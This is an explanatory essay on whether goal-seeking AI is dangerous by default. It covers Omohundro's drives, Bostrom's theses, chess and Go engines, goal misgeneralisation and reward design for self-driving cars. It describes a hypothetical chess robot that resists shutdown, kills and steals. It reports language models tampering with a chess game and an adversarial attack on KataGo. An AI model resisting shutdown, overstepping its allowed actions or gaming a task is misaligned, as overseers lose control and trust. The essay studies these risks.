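# Whether goal-directed optimisation makes advanced AI systems dangerous by default

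## What is the argument that goal-seeking machines are dangerous by default?

A long-standing argument in AI safety is that a capable enough machine will be dangerous if it pursues almost any goal, even a dull or kindly one. Staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping people from interfering all help a machine reach its goal, so a machine that is very good at reaching its goal will do those things, and sooner or later people will be in its way. The machine need not be conscious or hate anyone. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its best-known early form in 2007 and 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it more precise in 2012. It is still one of the main reasons people give for thinking that AI could cause human extinction.

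In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that even a chess-playing robot could do harm. He said that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, steal resources, and generally behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Omohundro's argument about a chess-playing robot hardly depends on the goal being chess. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world", choosing whichever actions are most likely to work. The definition covers any goal and any sort of program. A robot with no power plays no chess, so by its own measure a future in which somebody has unplugged it is close to worthless, and almost anything that prevents that future is better. *Rational agents have universal drives*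 (Omohundro, 2013) adds that if the robot expects an engineer to keep reaching for the plug, killing the engineer is better still, because a measure that counts only chess wins puts no negative weight on murder. Robbing a bank also scores well, because the money would pay for chess books and tutors. So does fending off a programmer who wants the robot to play draughts as well, because time spent on draughts is time lost to chess.

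*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to conditionals simple enough for a nine-year-old to follow. If a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on. These conditionals are hard to fault. But the robot in the example also knows it has a plug, can guess what the engineer will do next, can act on things other than chess pieces, and takes into account games it might play years from now. It is much less obvious that a machine would have all of these traits merely because it has a goal.

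### Bostrom's two theses, and what "default" means

Winning at chess is the robot's final goal, which it values for its own sake, while staying plugged in is an instrumental goal, pursued only as a means to winning. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made two claims about goals and intelligence, and most later writers use his names for them.

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. In that sense the thesis is fairly modest, since a search for the best plan can serve any goal. Bostrom's example is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. There are exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only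 what is possible, and Bostrom added that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice. In the argument for danger, the thesis answers the objection that anything clever enough to outwit humanity would be too wise to want to.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few means raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent here is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal without a person approving each step. Bostrom listed five such means: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. If a goal extends into the future, an agent can do more for it later if the agent still exists then. That gives the agent a reason to survive, though other reasons can outweigh it. Bostrom acknowledged that the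 reason to acquire resources has similar limits. An agent without the technology to turn raw materials into anything useful may not find them worth collecting, and strong rivals complicate the decision further.

Combining the two gives Bostrom's most worrying case, a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people while cooperation yields more digits, but it would immediately switch to destroying humanity if it came to expect more digits from that.

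The phrase "by default" has several meanings in this literature. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called self-protection and similar tendencies "drives" because they will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". In that sense, a car parked on a hill rolls down by default, even if a handbrake is enough to stop it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney uses a statistical sense in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He supposes that an agent's final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and counts a means as convergent if the agent will more likely than not pursue it. This approach assumes complete ignorance about the agent's goals, but developers know something about them. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a similar objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that human intentions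 and training methods will constrain the goals of real systems, so what holds for most possible goals may not hold for the goals those systems have.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes a much stronger claim than Omohundro. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) quotes his line that existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent loss, is "a plausible default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Bostrom's default is the catastrophe itself, whereas Omohundro's was a tendency that might lead to one. "Dangerous by default" is best reserved for the stronger claim that a system is likely to do catastrophic harm unless someone takes specific precautions and they work. One can accept the tendency and still doubt the catastrophe. In 2016 Omohundro saw no reason to stop building autonomous systems, and no evidence that giving them goals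 in line with human values would be extremely hard.

### Five premises

Getting from "the machine has a goal" to "the machine is dangerous by default" takes several steps, and the chess story runs them together. Separated, they are:

1. Advanced AI systems will pursue goals.
2. For most goals, survival, resources and influence are useful.
3. The systems will take those means even at great cost to people.
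4. Their goals will not contain what would restrain them.
5. They will be able to succeed.

If premise 1 alone is enough to establish the conclusion, every advanced system that pursues goals should be presumed a threat until someone proves otherwise. If more is needed, the danger depends on facts about particular machines, which their designers may be able to change.

Omohundro makes premise 1 true of every intelligent system by definition, which doesn't establish that it is true of the systems companies will actually build. Bales and colleagues point out that both of Bostrom's theses also assume that systems have goals. There are still decent reasons to expect goals. Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the argument, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, includes the premise that people will have strong incentives to build capable agents. That seems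 right, because a machine that can be given an objective and achieve it on its own saves a lot of labour. Some authors also offer "coherence arguments", according to which a system that maximises nothing in particular can be exploited.

What counts as pursuing a goal is less clear. One workable test is whether we can predict well what a system does in new situations by asking what would best bring about some outcome. Systems can pass this test to very different degrees. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a spectrum with a thermostat at one end and, towards the other, a machine that would fund research, influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. The chess robot also belongs towards that end, as an expected utility maximiser, an idealised agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on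 one fixed scale. But Grace also imagines a household robot made of an enormous number of if-then reflexes, which keeps the house tidy but has no tendency to look for strange new ways of doing so. If buyers mostly want machines like that, premise 1 could be true in the everyday sense of pursuing a goal but false in the sense that the rest of the argument requires.

Premise 2 looks solid when read loosely, and some theorems are meant to make it exact, but Premise 3 doesn't follow from it. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence connects "useful" to "likely to be pursued" only with the word "implying". Thorstad uses money as an example of the gap. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Seizing permanent control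 of humanity, which the argument has to predict, is far more extreme than robbing a bank.

A defender can answer that Thorstad stays out of the bank because of Thorstad's other values, whereas the chess robot has only one goal. This is a fair answer, and premise 3 is close to true for a machine with one all-consuming goal, but the argument then depends more on premise 4. A machine with several goals might still do terrible things if it gives too little weight to people, or so much to something else that people hardly count. A defender would then have to show that its goals will be that badly out of balance.

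Orthogonality supports premise 4 less than one might expect, because the fact that a highly intelligent machine could lack all concern for people doesn't make it likely that the next one will. Tarsney points out that the argument also needs the claim that it is hard to align an agent with a chosen set of values, or at least hard to be confident of having done so before the agent is deployed. Tarsney is unsure whether this claim is true. People who make the case in public often rely instead on the claim that most possible goals have no place for humans. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found that claim as a step in the case for extinction by misaligned superintelligence, which appeared in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. The claim may be true, but it doesn't show that a machine is likely to have such a goal, because a machine's goals aren't picked at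 random.

Thorstad offers some evidence against this argument. When asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system will act, but it counts against the old idea that a machine would follow its instructions to a monstrous conclusion because it couldn't understand what people meant by them.

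The argument must also show that such systems could succeed. Bales and colleagues give three ways in which AI systems might acquire great power: by being far more capable than people at the relevant tasks, by being very numerous, since software is easy to copy, or by receiving power from people who find it convenient to hand it over. None of these requires a hostile robot. But gaining power would not by itself end humanity's prospects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says a separate argument is needed to explain why safeguards would fail and why humanity would permanently lose its chances of survival or recovery. It finds no general level of capability at which useful assistance becomes an existential danger.

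### Three things called optimisation

People often support premise 1 by saying that AI systems "optimise". Optimising means selecting the option that scores highest on some measure, called the objective. But people use "optimise" for at least three different things.

In training, a learning algorithm optimises a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it so that its output scores better on an objective the developers chose. This optimisation stops when training stops, and the network is left with a learned policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation.

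The running system may also optimise by search, which means it generates possible plans, predicts how each would turn out and picks the best. A phone's route planner does this when it compares many routes by predicted travel time and displays the quickest. If developers have trained its traffic forecasts on past journeys, the product contains two objectives, because training selected for accurate forecasts while the search selects for short travel times.

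Some behaviour only looks aimed at an outcome. A thermostat may seem to be trying to keep a room near 20 degrees, but it only switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another. If someone opens a window in January, it will keep the heating on while the warmth escapes, because it never compares one future with another. *System and agents*, from a University of Oxford course, makes the same point about a robot vacuum cleaner, which cleans the room without any internal representation of a clean room.

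*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possibilities and scores them against an objective that the system itself represents. By that definition, a bottle cap is not an optimiser, however well it keeps the water in, because the optimising was done by the person who designed it. An ordinary image classifier is not one either, because the optimising was done by its training algorithm. The paper also shows that a looser definition would be uninformative, since any object, even a brick, perfectly maximises the objective of behaving exactly as it does. Being able to describe something as maximising an objective is therefore no evidence that it has a goal.

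Their distinction may be too strict for judging danger. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*, a reply to them, separates selection, which means trying out options and comparing them, from control, which means steering along the single path that actually happens. A heat-seeking missile may steer by fixed formulae, with a simple model of where the target is and no search over plans, but it is still dangerous. Demski thinks powerful steering without search could also go badly wrong, though not through a deliberately planned betrayal.

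The chess robot's kind of danger requires planning, though. The robot protects its plug because it compares a future in which it stays on with one in which it doesn't. We can't conclude that a system makes such a comparison just because developers *trained* it to win games or because it behaves *as if* it had a goal.

### Four questions to put to a machine

How far the chess robot's reasoning applies to a real machine depends mostly on the machine's objective, its option set (everything it can choose between), how much of the world it models, and its horizon (how far into the future consequences count in its choices).

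| | Objective | Option set | What it models | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A set temperature, implicit in its rule | Heating on or off | Nothing beyond the current reading | None |
| Route planner | Shortest predicted travel time | Routes on its map | Roads and traffic | One journey |
| Omohundro's chess robot | Games won | Anything a robot can do, by hand or over a network | Itself, its plug, the engineer's intentions | All future games |

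The robot's objective is no more ruthless than the route planner's, since neither mentions human welfare. It gets most of the attention because "win at chess" sounds so innocent. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a sceptical blog post from the Dutch university group Responsible Intelligent Systems, sums up Omohundro's worry as the idea that for goal-seeking systems the goals always justify the means. In a way this is true of the route planner, which would send its user past a school at closing time if that best met its objective. But it can only choose between roads, which limits the harm it can do.

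A short horizon can also remove the reason to gather resources. Grace observes that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess, because the improvement would come after the game had ended. Omohundro's robot has reason to gather resources because its goal counts wins over an unlimited future, an assumption that "plays to win" doesn't include. The world model matters too, because a system that represents nothing about its own power supply can't plan to protect it.

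More computing power alone doesn't change these answers. A route planner that runs a thousand times faster finds the same routes sooner. But if it could control the city's traffic lights and model their effect on traffic, it could shorten a driver's trip by turning the lights red for everyone else.

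## Does a game-playing program want to win?

Omohundro's chess robot is imaginary, but real chess programs have been getting stronger since IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997. Few machines have a plainer objective, so chess programs are a good test of how much we can predict about a machine's behaviour from its goal alone.

### How a chess program picks a move

For decades the strongest chess programs used minimax search. The program lists every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each, and so on, which produces a branching tree of possible games. It scores the positions where a game ends, say +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and then works backwards. If V(s) is the value of a position s to the program, and s′ stands for any position one legal move later, then:

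- V(s) = the largest V(s′), when it is the program's turn
- V(s) = the smallest V(s′), when it is the opponent's turn

Suppose move A allows two replies, one that leads to a win for the program and one that leads to a loss, while both replies to move B lead to a draw. A is worth −1, because a competent opponent will choose the reply that beats the program. B is worth 0, so the program plays B. It can also use a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Once it has calculated that B guarantees a draw, it can drop A as soon as it finds the losing reply, because no other reply could make A the better move.

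Chess has too many possible continuations to search to the end, so these programs stop at some depth and estimate who is ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, measured features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. So most of the time the search was maximising a stand-in for winning that people had designed and tuned.

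The same paper introduced AlphaZero, which replaces the hand-made estimate with a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, which works as a rough guide to which moves deserve attention, and a single number that predicts the result of the game. AlphaZero then runs a few hundred simulated lines of play. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest score on a formula, which Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, write in essentially this form:

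score of a move = Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result predicted by the simulations that have included the move so far, and P is the probability the network assigns to the move. N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and C sets how much the search explores. The search therefore favours a move if its results have been good so far, or if the network gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes that estimate in the average for every move that led there. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

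AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours by playing 44 million games against itself. The rules determined the result of each game, and training adjusted the network to predict results more accurately and to give move probabilities closer to those the search had produced. The training objective rewarded the network for the accuracy of these predictions, not for winning. AlphaZero wins because the search uses the predictions to choose moves. In 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

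AlphaZero's objective, as a complete program, is the best expected result in the current game, and its options are the legal moves. The network has 4,672 outputs for chess, each representing a way to move a piece from one square to another, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. No output represents unplugging the opponent, so the search never scores that action. This, rather than fairness or fear of getting caught, is why the program doesn't do it.

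AlphaZero's model is just as narrow. Its input covers the pieces, the recent positions, whose turn it is, castling rights and a few counters, and the simulator it plans with contains only the rules of chess. Its planning horizon is the end of the game, where each simulation receives its score and stops. Nearly the same is true of Stockfish, although it works very differently. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80 thousand. Extra speed lets either program search further into the same tree, but the tree contains only chess positions, so neither program can consider the possibility of being switched off.

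### Shah's two tic-tac-toe players

This leaves open whether such a program has a goal at all. To think about that question, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah imagines two programs that play tic-tac-toe in his 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One reads the rules and finds its moves by minimax, and the other looks them up in a giant table that lists a move for every position. If the table is good, nobody could tell the two programs apart by watching ordinary games.

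Suppose the winning condition is reversed, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. If a player has the top-left and top-middle squares and the top-right is free, both programs take the top-right square under the old rule and win. Under the new rule, the minimax player gives that move a score of −1 and looks for another, while the lookup table still holds the old entry, so the program using it takes the square and loses. Only the minimax player now looks as if it is trying to win.

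Shah concludes that the test of whether a system has a goal is whether we can predict what it does in *new* circumstances by asking what would best achieve that goal. Good performance in familiar circumstances is weak evidence of a goal, because a lookup table can match it. The test suits the argument for danger because that argument is also a prediction about new circumstances. Someone who says a machine will stop people from switching it off is predicting what it will do the first time somebody tries.

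The reversed rule is not a completely clean test, though. The minimax player adapts only because someone gives it the new rule. If its programmer had built "three in a row scores +1" into the code, it would go on skilfully making rows and lose just as the table does. The goal "make three in a row" also predicts the table's moves very well, because the table has a good move for every position. To distinguish the minimax player from the table, we need a change that the table has no entry for, such as a four-by-four board. A minimax player given the legal moves for that board can still work out how to get a row, while the table can't produce a move at all.

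Shah also acknowledges that anything, even a brick, can be described as perfectly maximising some goal. The lookup table's goal, for example, could be to follow the lookup table. Shah wants to exclude such cases but doesn't have a theory of where to draw the line. This may not matter much in practice. Attributing a goal to a system is useful when the goal is much shorter to state than a list of everything the system does and still lets us predict correctly what it does in new cases.

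### Whose goal is it?

The Dutch group Responsible Intelligent Systems would say that the goal of winning belongs to the people who write the algorithm and define the space it searches, and that this discussion is wrong to attribute it to the program. On their view, this holds whether the program uses hand-written rules or a neural network.

They seem to be right about the lookup table, since whoever filled it in did all the planning and the table only stores the results. But if a programmer drops a minus sign in a minimax program, so that a loss scores +1, the program will search for ways to get itself checkmated, even in positions the programmer has never seen. The programmer still wants it to win, so anyone predicting its next move should use the scoring rule rather than the programmer's wishes. By Shah's test, the program has a goal that differs from the programmer's. The argument for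 danger doesn't depend on whether the program has a goal in the way a person does. The Dutch group themselves accept that talking about a program's goals may be useful to designers.

Their main objection is better. They argue that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space that people gave it, so no amount of computing power could lead the program to look for tactics outside chess. This is correct about AlphaZero, but they present it as an answer to Omohundro in general, and it depends entirely on the search space staying small. Suppose someone added the option "disconnect the opponent" to a minimax program and programmed its simulator to count a disconnection as a forfeit. With the same goal and algorithm as before, the program would choose that option on its first move in every game, because nothing scores higher than a certain win.

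The group accept the point about wider search spaces. They write that if we taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, we shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. But they think that raising such cases begs the question, since somebody had to put the extra options in. Companies put extra options into their products all the time, because a program that can do more things is more useful. The objection is a good defence of chess programs, but it has little bearing on the systems people are now building.

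### Networks that play without searching

Shah's pair leaves out the kind of program that matters most today, which neither searches explicitly nor looks up stored answers. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built one for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from 10 million human games, about 15 billion estimates in all. Then they trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. To play, the program rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest rating, without examining the opponent's replies.

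The network reached a rating of 2895 at fast chess against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, though barely more than 1% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. It can't be a lookup table, because it also plays well in the new positions that nearly every chess game soon reaches.

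Oddly, though, the program sometimes fails to win when it is far ahead. Stockfish's estimate was 100% for any position with a forced checkmate, whether the mate was three moves away or thirty, so the network learned to give all such moves the same top rating. It may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and drift into a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues had to patch this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the five best moves all rated above 99%. A player who wanted to win would finish the game, so "it picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning" describes this program better than "it tries to win". The two descriptions predict different play when every option looks perfect.

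Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a test similar to Shah's on a network of the same size, trained to copy the move Stockfish rated best. They tested it on Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and on Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at ordinary chess, fifth at Chess960 and last at Horde.

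In Horde, the network made legal moves about 96% of the time, in positions unlike anything in its training. It won 76 of 250 games as Black, with the new objective of capturing everything, but only 31 as White, with an army of pawns and the ordinary objective of checkmate. Capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too, so Black's better results may reflect an old habit rather than a grasp of the new goal. Nobody told the network that the rules had changed, and its only clue was the missing king. Regular Stockfish, which does search, couldn't enter the Horde tournament because its objective is checkmate and White had no king. The researchers had to use a variant built for such games. Neither kind of program simply pursues winning under whatever rules apply.

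Search doesn't fully protect AlphaZero either. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) blocked a square of the board with a brick and moved the brick after training. Minimax and plain tree search, which don't use a trained network, coped better with the change than AlphaZero did. Letting AlphaZero look further ahead wasn't enough to fix this in some of the new layouts, though training it on more varied layouts helped.

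Tamassia and Böhmer explain how this can happen, using small mazes in which they moved the gaps in the walls after training. The network still gives a high value to the square in front of a gap that has since closed. The search keeps returning to that square, and each simulated bump into the wall lowers its estimate only slightly, so the program can use up its planning time there. With unlimited time it would correct the mistake. Tamassia and Böhmer got nearly optimal behaviour from limited planning time by combining three changes: the search follows its best estimate more greedily, keeps its earlier calculations from one step to the next, and avoids going round in circles. AlphaZero's goal of reaching the exit was the same throughout, so how well that goal predicted its path depended on details of the search.

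### What researchers found inside

A network that plays well without an explicit search might have learned to do something like a search internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. They switched off its external search and studied only the network that proposes moves. From 900,000 puzzles they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solves and a weaker version doesn't, because they expected these to be hard to solve by rules of thumb.

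Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can interfere with one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered position, then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network plans ahead, the square where the player's follow-up move will land should matter a lot. Interfering with that square partway through the network cut the odds of the right answer enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Interfering with the most sensitive of the unrelated squares would have lowered it only to about 37%. A small classifier they trained on the network's internal numbers also predicted the player's follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

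*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network represents positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, although the signal for the seventh is faint. The network also seems to represent more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares belonging to one good line, it often switched to the alternative. The amount of look-ahead varied a great deal with the type of position.

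This is pretty strong evidence that training can produce planning that nobody programmed. But look-ahead alone doesn't show that the program has an internal objective, which Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser.

Finding the winning move doesn't guarantee that the network will play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first partway through, but the last layers replaced it with another move. In about two thirds of these cases, the replacement was a quiet move, while the winning move usually involved a sacrifice. The network's look-ahead was working normally. A separate part of the network, which predicts results, rated the position after the winning move above the position after the chosen one 97% of the time.

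Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play overrides the calculation. To test this, they adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. They also checked whether the training objective was the cause by running the search that had supplied the network's training targets. On these puzzles the search put an average of 93% of its visits on the right move, so the objective would have favoured the solution. The caution presumably helps in most ordinary games and carries over to positions where it is a mistake.

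This network computes a win, in some sense registers that it is a win, and plays something else. There is probably no sharp answer to whether a network like this wants to win. The complete engine is a clearer case, because with the external search restored and enough time, it finds the winning moves again.

### Blind spots and wrong goals

Even a complete engine can fail badly. KataGo is a Go program that plays far above human level and, like AlphaZero, combines a network with a search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. The most effective attack draws KataGo into a fight over a ring-shaped group of stones, and it worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. The attacking program was not a strong Go player, and its earliest version lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers,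 a Go expert, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker, using a larger and more oblong ring, still won 56% of its games against the updated program when the program searched about 65,000 positions per move. The original attack won more often against the undefended program, so the extra training helped but didn't remove the weakness.

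These results are evidence against the idea that a machine with a goal will find whatever route leads to it. But they don't show that KataGo lacks a goal, just as walking into a trap at chess doesn't show that a person didn't want to win. KataGo appears to misjudge the ring, and its moves make sense as attempts to win given that mistake. Shah's test conflates having a goal with being able to work out how to achieve it, since "what would best achieve the goal" is a poor guide to the behaviour of a system that can't work that out.

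A system would be more dangerous if it kept its abilities in new circumstances but used them for something other than what it was trained to do. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale in 2022, in their work on goal misgeneralisation. They trained agents in a simple maze game that gave a reward for each chest opened, and every chest needed a key. Chests were plentiful during training and keys were scarce, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents went on collecting keys, including ones they had no use for.

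An agent like this moves around the maze well. "Collect keys" predicts what it does in the new mazes better than "open chests", which is what the designers rewarded. The agent may only have a habit of walking towards keys, which would look much the same as a goal of having them. Either way, the objective used in training didn't determine what the agent did in the new mazes. If the same thing happened in a much more capable system, its designers could specify the right objective and still get the wrong behaviour. The mistake was harmless here because the agent could do nothing worse than pick up extra keys.

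### The same goal with more options

In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told language models to beat a chess engine. They gave the models a way to enter moves and also access to a computer. Some models sometimes tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine.

The language model had the same goal as AlphaZero but far more options. The Dutch group had predicted roughly this for programs whose options extend beyond the game. A language model also represents far more of the world than AlphaZero does, which matters just as much. Connecting AlphaZero to a computer's command line would achieve nothing, because its simulator can't predict what a command does. A language model was trained on a great deal of text about computers, so it can work out that changing the game is another way to get the result.

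How worrying this is depends partly on the instruction. Someone who asks a model to beat a chess engine and gives it a computer hasn't said that only legal moves count. The model might reasonably take the task to be a computer puzzle and do what it thinks it was asked to do. But most people who ask for a win at chess don't expect to have to rule out tampering, and an assistant that needs every such rule spelled out will eventually face a case where nobody thought of the rule. We can't tell from the experiment whether the model misread the request or understood it and disregarded it. The experiment does show that pursuing a goal that is harmless on a chessboard can lead to cheating when cheating is possible.

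It falls short of Omohundro's robot, which also gathers resources for its future games. Like the player in Grace's timed chess game, AlphaZero never has later games to prepare for, and the same may be true of a language model with one game to win.

This argument doesn't rule out tampering, which would help the program before the game ends. It also doesn't rule out taking over a faster computer in the middle of the game, if the program could do that quickly enough. A short horizon rules out actions that take too long to help, but whether it rules out harm depends on how much a system can do in the time it has. Grace adds that people mostly plan years ahead and rarely a hundred years ahead, so there may not be much money in building machines with very distant goals. But developers might also build such machines by accident, and Grace thinks it is unclear whether training a system on short tasks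 would tend to produce very distant goals.

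## What does a self-driving car optimise, and how does that cause harm?

Like chess programs, self-driving cars have few options and plan only a short way ahead, but their actions on public roads can kill people. Companies have to report crashes and defects to regulators, so we know a fair amount about what happens when a machine pursues a slightly wrong objective around people.

### How the car chooses a path

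A conventional driving system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. It builds a picture of its surroundings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
2. It predicts where each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian will go over the next few seconds.
3. It generates candidate paths for itself, such as braking, holding its speed or moving left.
4. It scores each path by adding up weighted costs for things like delay, collision risk and harsh braking.
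5. It follows the cheapest path for a fraction of a second, then starts again.

Suppose a parked van blocks part of the lane. The car can wait for a wide gap in the oncoming traffic or squeeze past now. If delay and collisions are the only costs, and w is the weight on collisions, then:

cost = seconds lost + w × probability of a collision

| Path | Seconds lost | Probability of a collision | Cost at w = 1,000 | Cost at w = 2,000 |
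|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 0.001 | 7 | 8 |
| Fast | 1 | 0.004 | 5 | 9 |

At a weight of 1,000 the car squeezes past, and at 2,000 it waits. The switch comes at about 1,667, where the two costs are equal. The weight is the number of seconds of delay that count as much as one collision, so even the "cautious" car, with a weight of 2,000, treats a crash as about as bad as arriving 33 minutes late. But a very high weight can cause excessive waiting. At a weight of a million, the slow path costs 1,006, so if waiting behind the van carries no risk, the car will wait up to about 17 minutes before taking even that path.

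Researchers have been surprisingly casual about choosing the weights in a self-driving car's objective. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) penalises a simulated car for getting close to obstacles, straying from its desired speed, and changing lane or accelerating unnecessarily. Its five weights, which range from 0.01 to 20, came from trial and error.

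*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examines a set of published reward functions, which are scoring rules for training a car by trial and error. For each one, it calculates the crash rate at which driving scores no better than refusing to move. Even under the most risk-averse of them, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States would score at least as well by driving as by refusing to move. One defence of the low crash penalties is that harsh ones would teach a car early in training not to drive. The paper's reply, which seems right, is that the reward is supposed to state what people want from the car, and what they want doesn't change as its driving improves.

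The form of the penalty matters too. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the simplest version subtracts points only for a collision, so a near miss scores the same as a safe pass. The review also found that none of the industry's safety standards defines safety in a way developers could put into a reward function. These are all research systems. Companies rarely publish the weights used in their commercial cars, which are presumably much stricter about collisions.

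### Cars that learn from human drivers

Developers can avoid choosing weights by using imitation learning, in which they record human drivers and train a neural network to predict the path each driver took. End-to-end models take this furthest, using one network to turn camera images directly into a path. By 2025, Tesla and the British company Wayve were building driving systems this way.

A network trained to imitate human drivers still balances time against risk, but it learns that balance from the recorded drivers' habits, including bad ones, rather than from explicit weights. The training objective is also a poor measure of good driving. If it counts only distance from the human's path, driving half a metre too far to the left is the same error whether that space holds a cyclist or is empty. Some developers therefore train the network further in simulation, with rewards for progress and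 penalties for crashes, but they must then choose how to weight them again.

Even a perfect training objective wouldn't guarantee the right behaviour. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) give three reasons why a trained model almost never fully satisfies its objective: a finite network can't represent the ideal solution exactly, its training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best settings the network could have. The second is probably the most worrying for a car, because some of the most dangerous situations on the road are among the rarest. Such errors are also harder to trace in an end-to-end model, which may have no separate prediction or weight for an engineer to inspect.

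### Objectives that leave something out

A misspecified objective omits or misweighs something its designers care about. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimise for it. For example, a company might count harsh braking because it is a sign of poor driving, but a car that optimises hard for a low count can improve its score by not braking when it should.

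*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for objectives that omit some of what people value. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and human utility rises with each one, but limited resources stop them all from rising together. A robot receives a fixed objective that depends on only some of the attributes. It keeps changing the world to raise its score, which either reaches a maximum or grows without limit.

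Their first result is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise something in its objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, but the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. Anyone who checked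 at that point would think the system was working very well. But the total then falls as the system keeps shifting resources. If nothing can go below zero, it stops with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.

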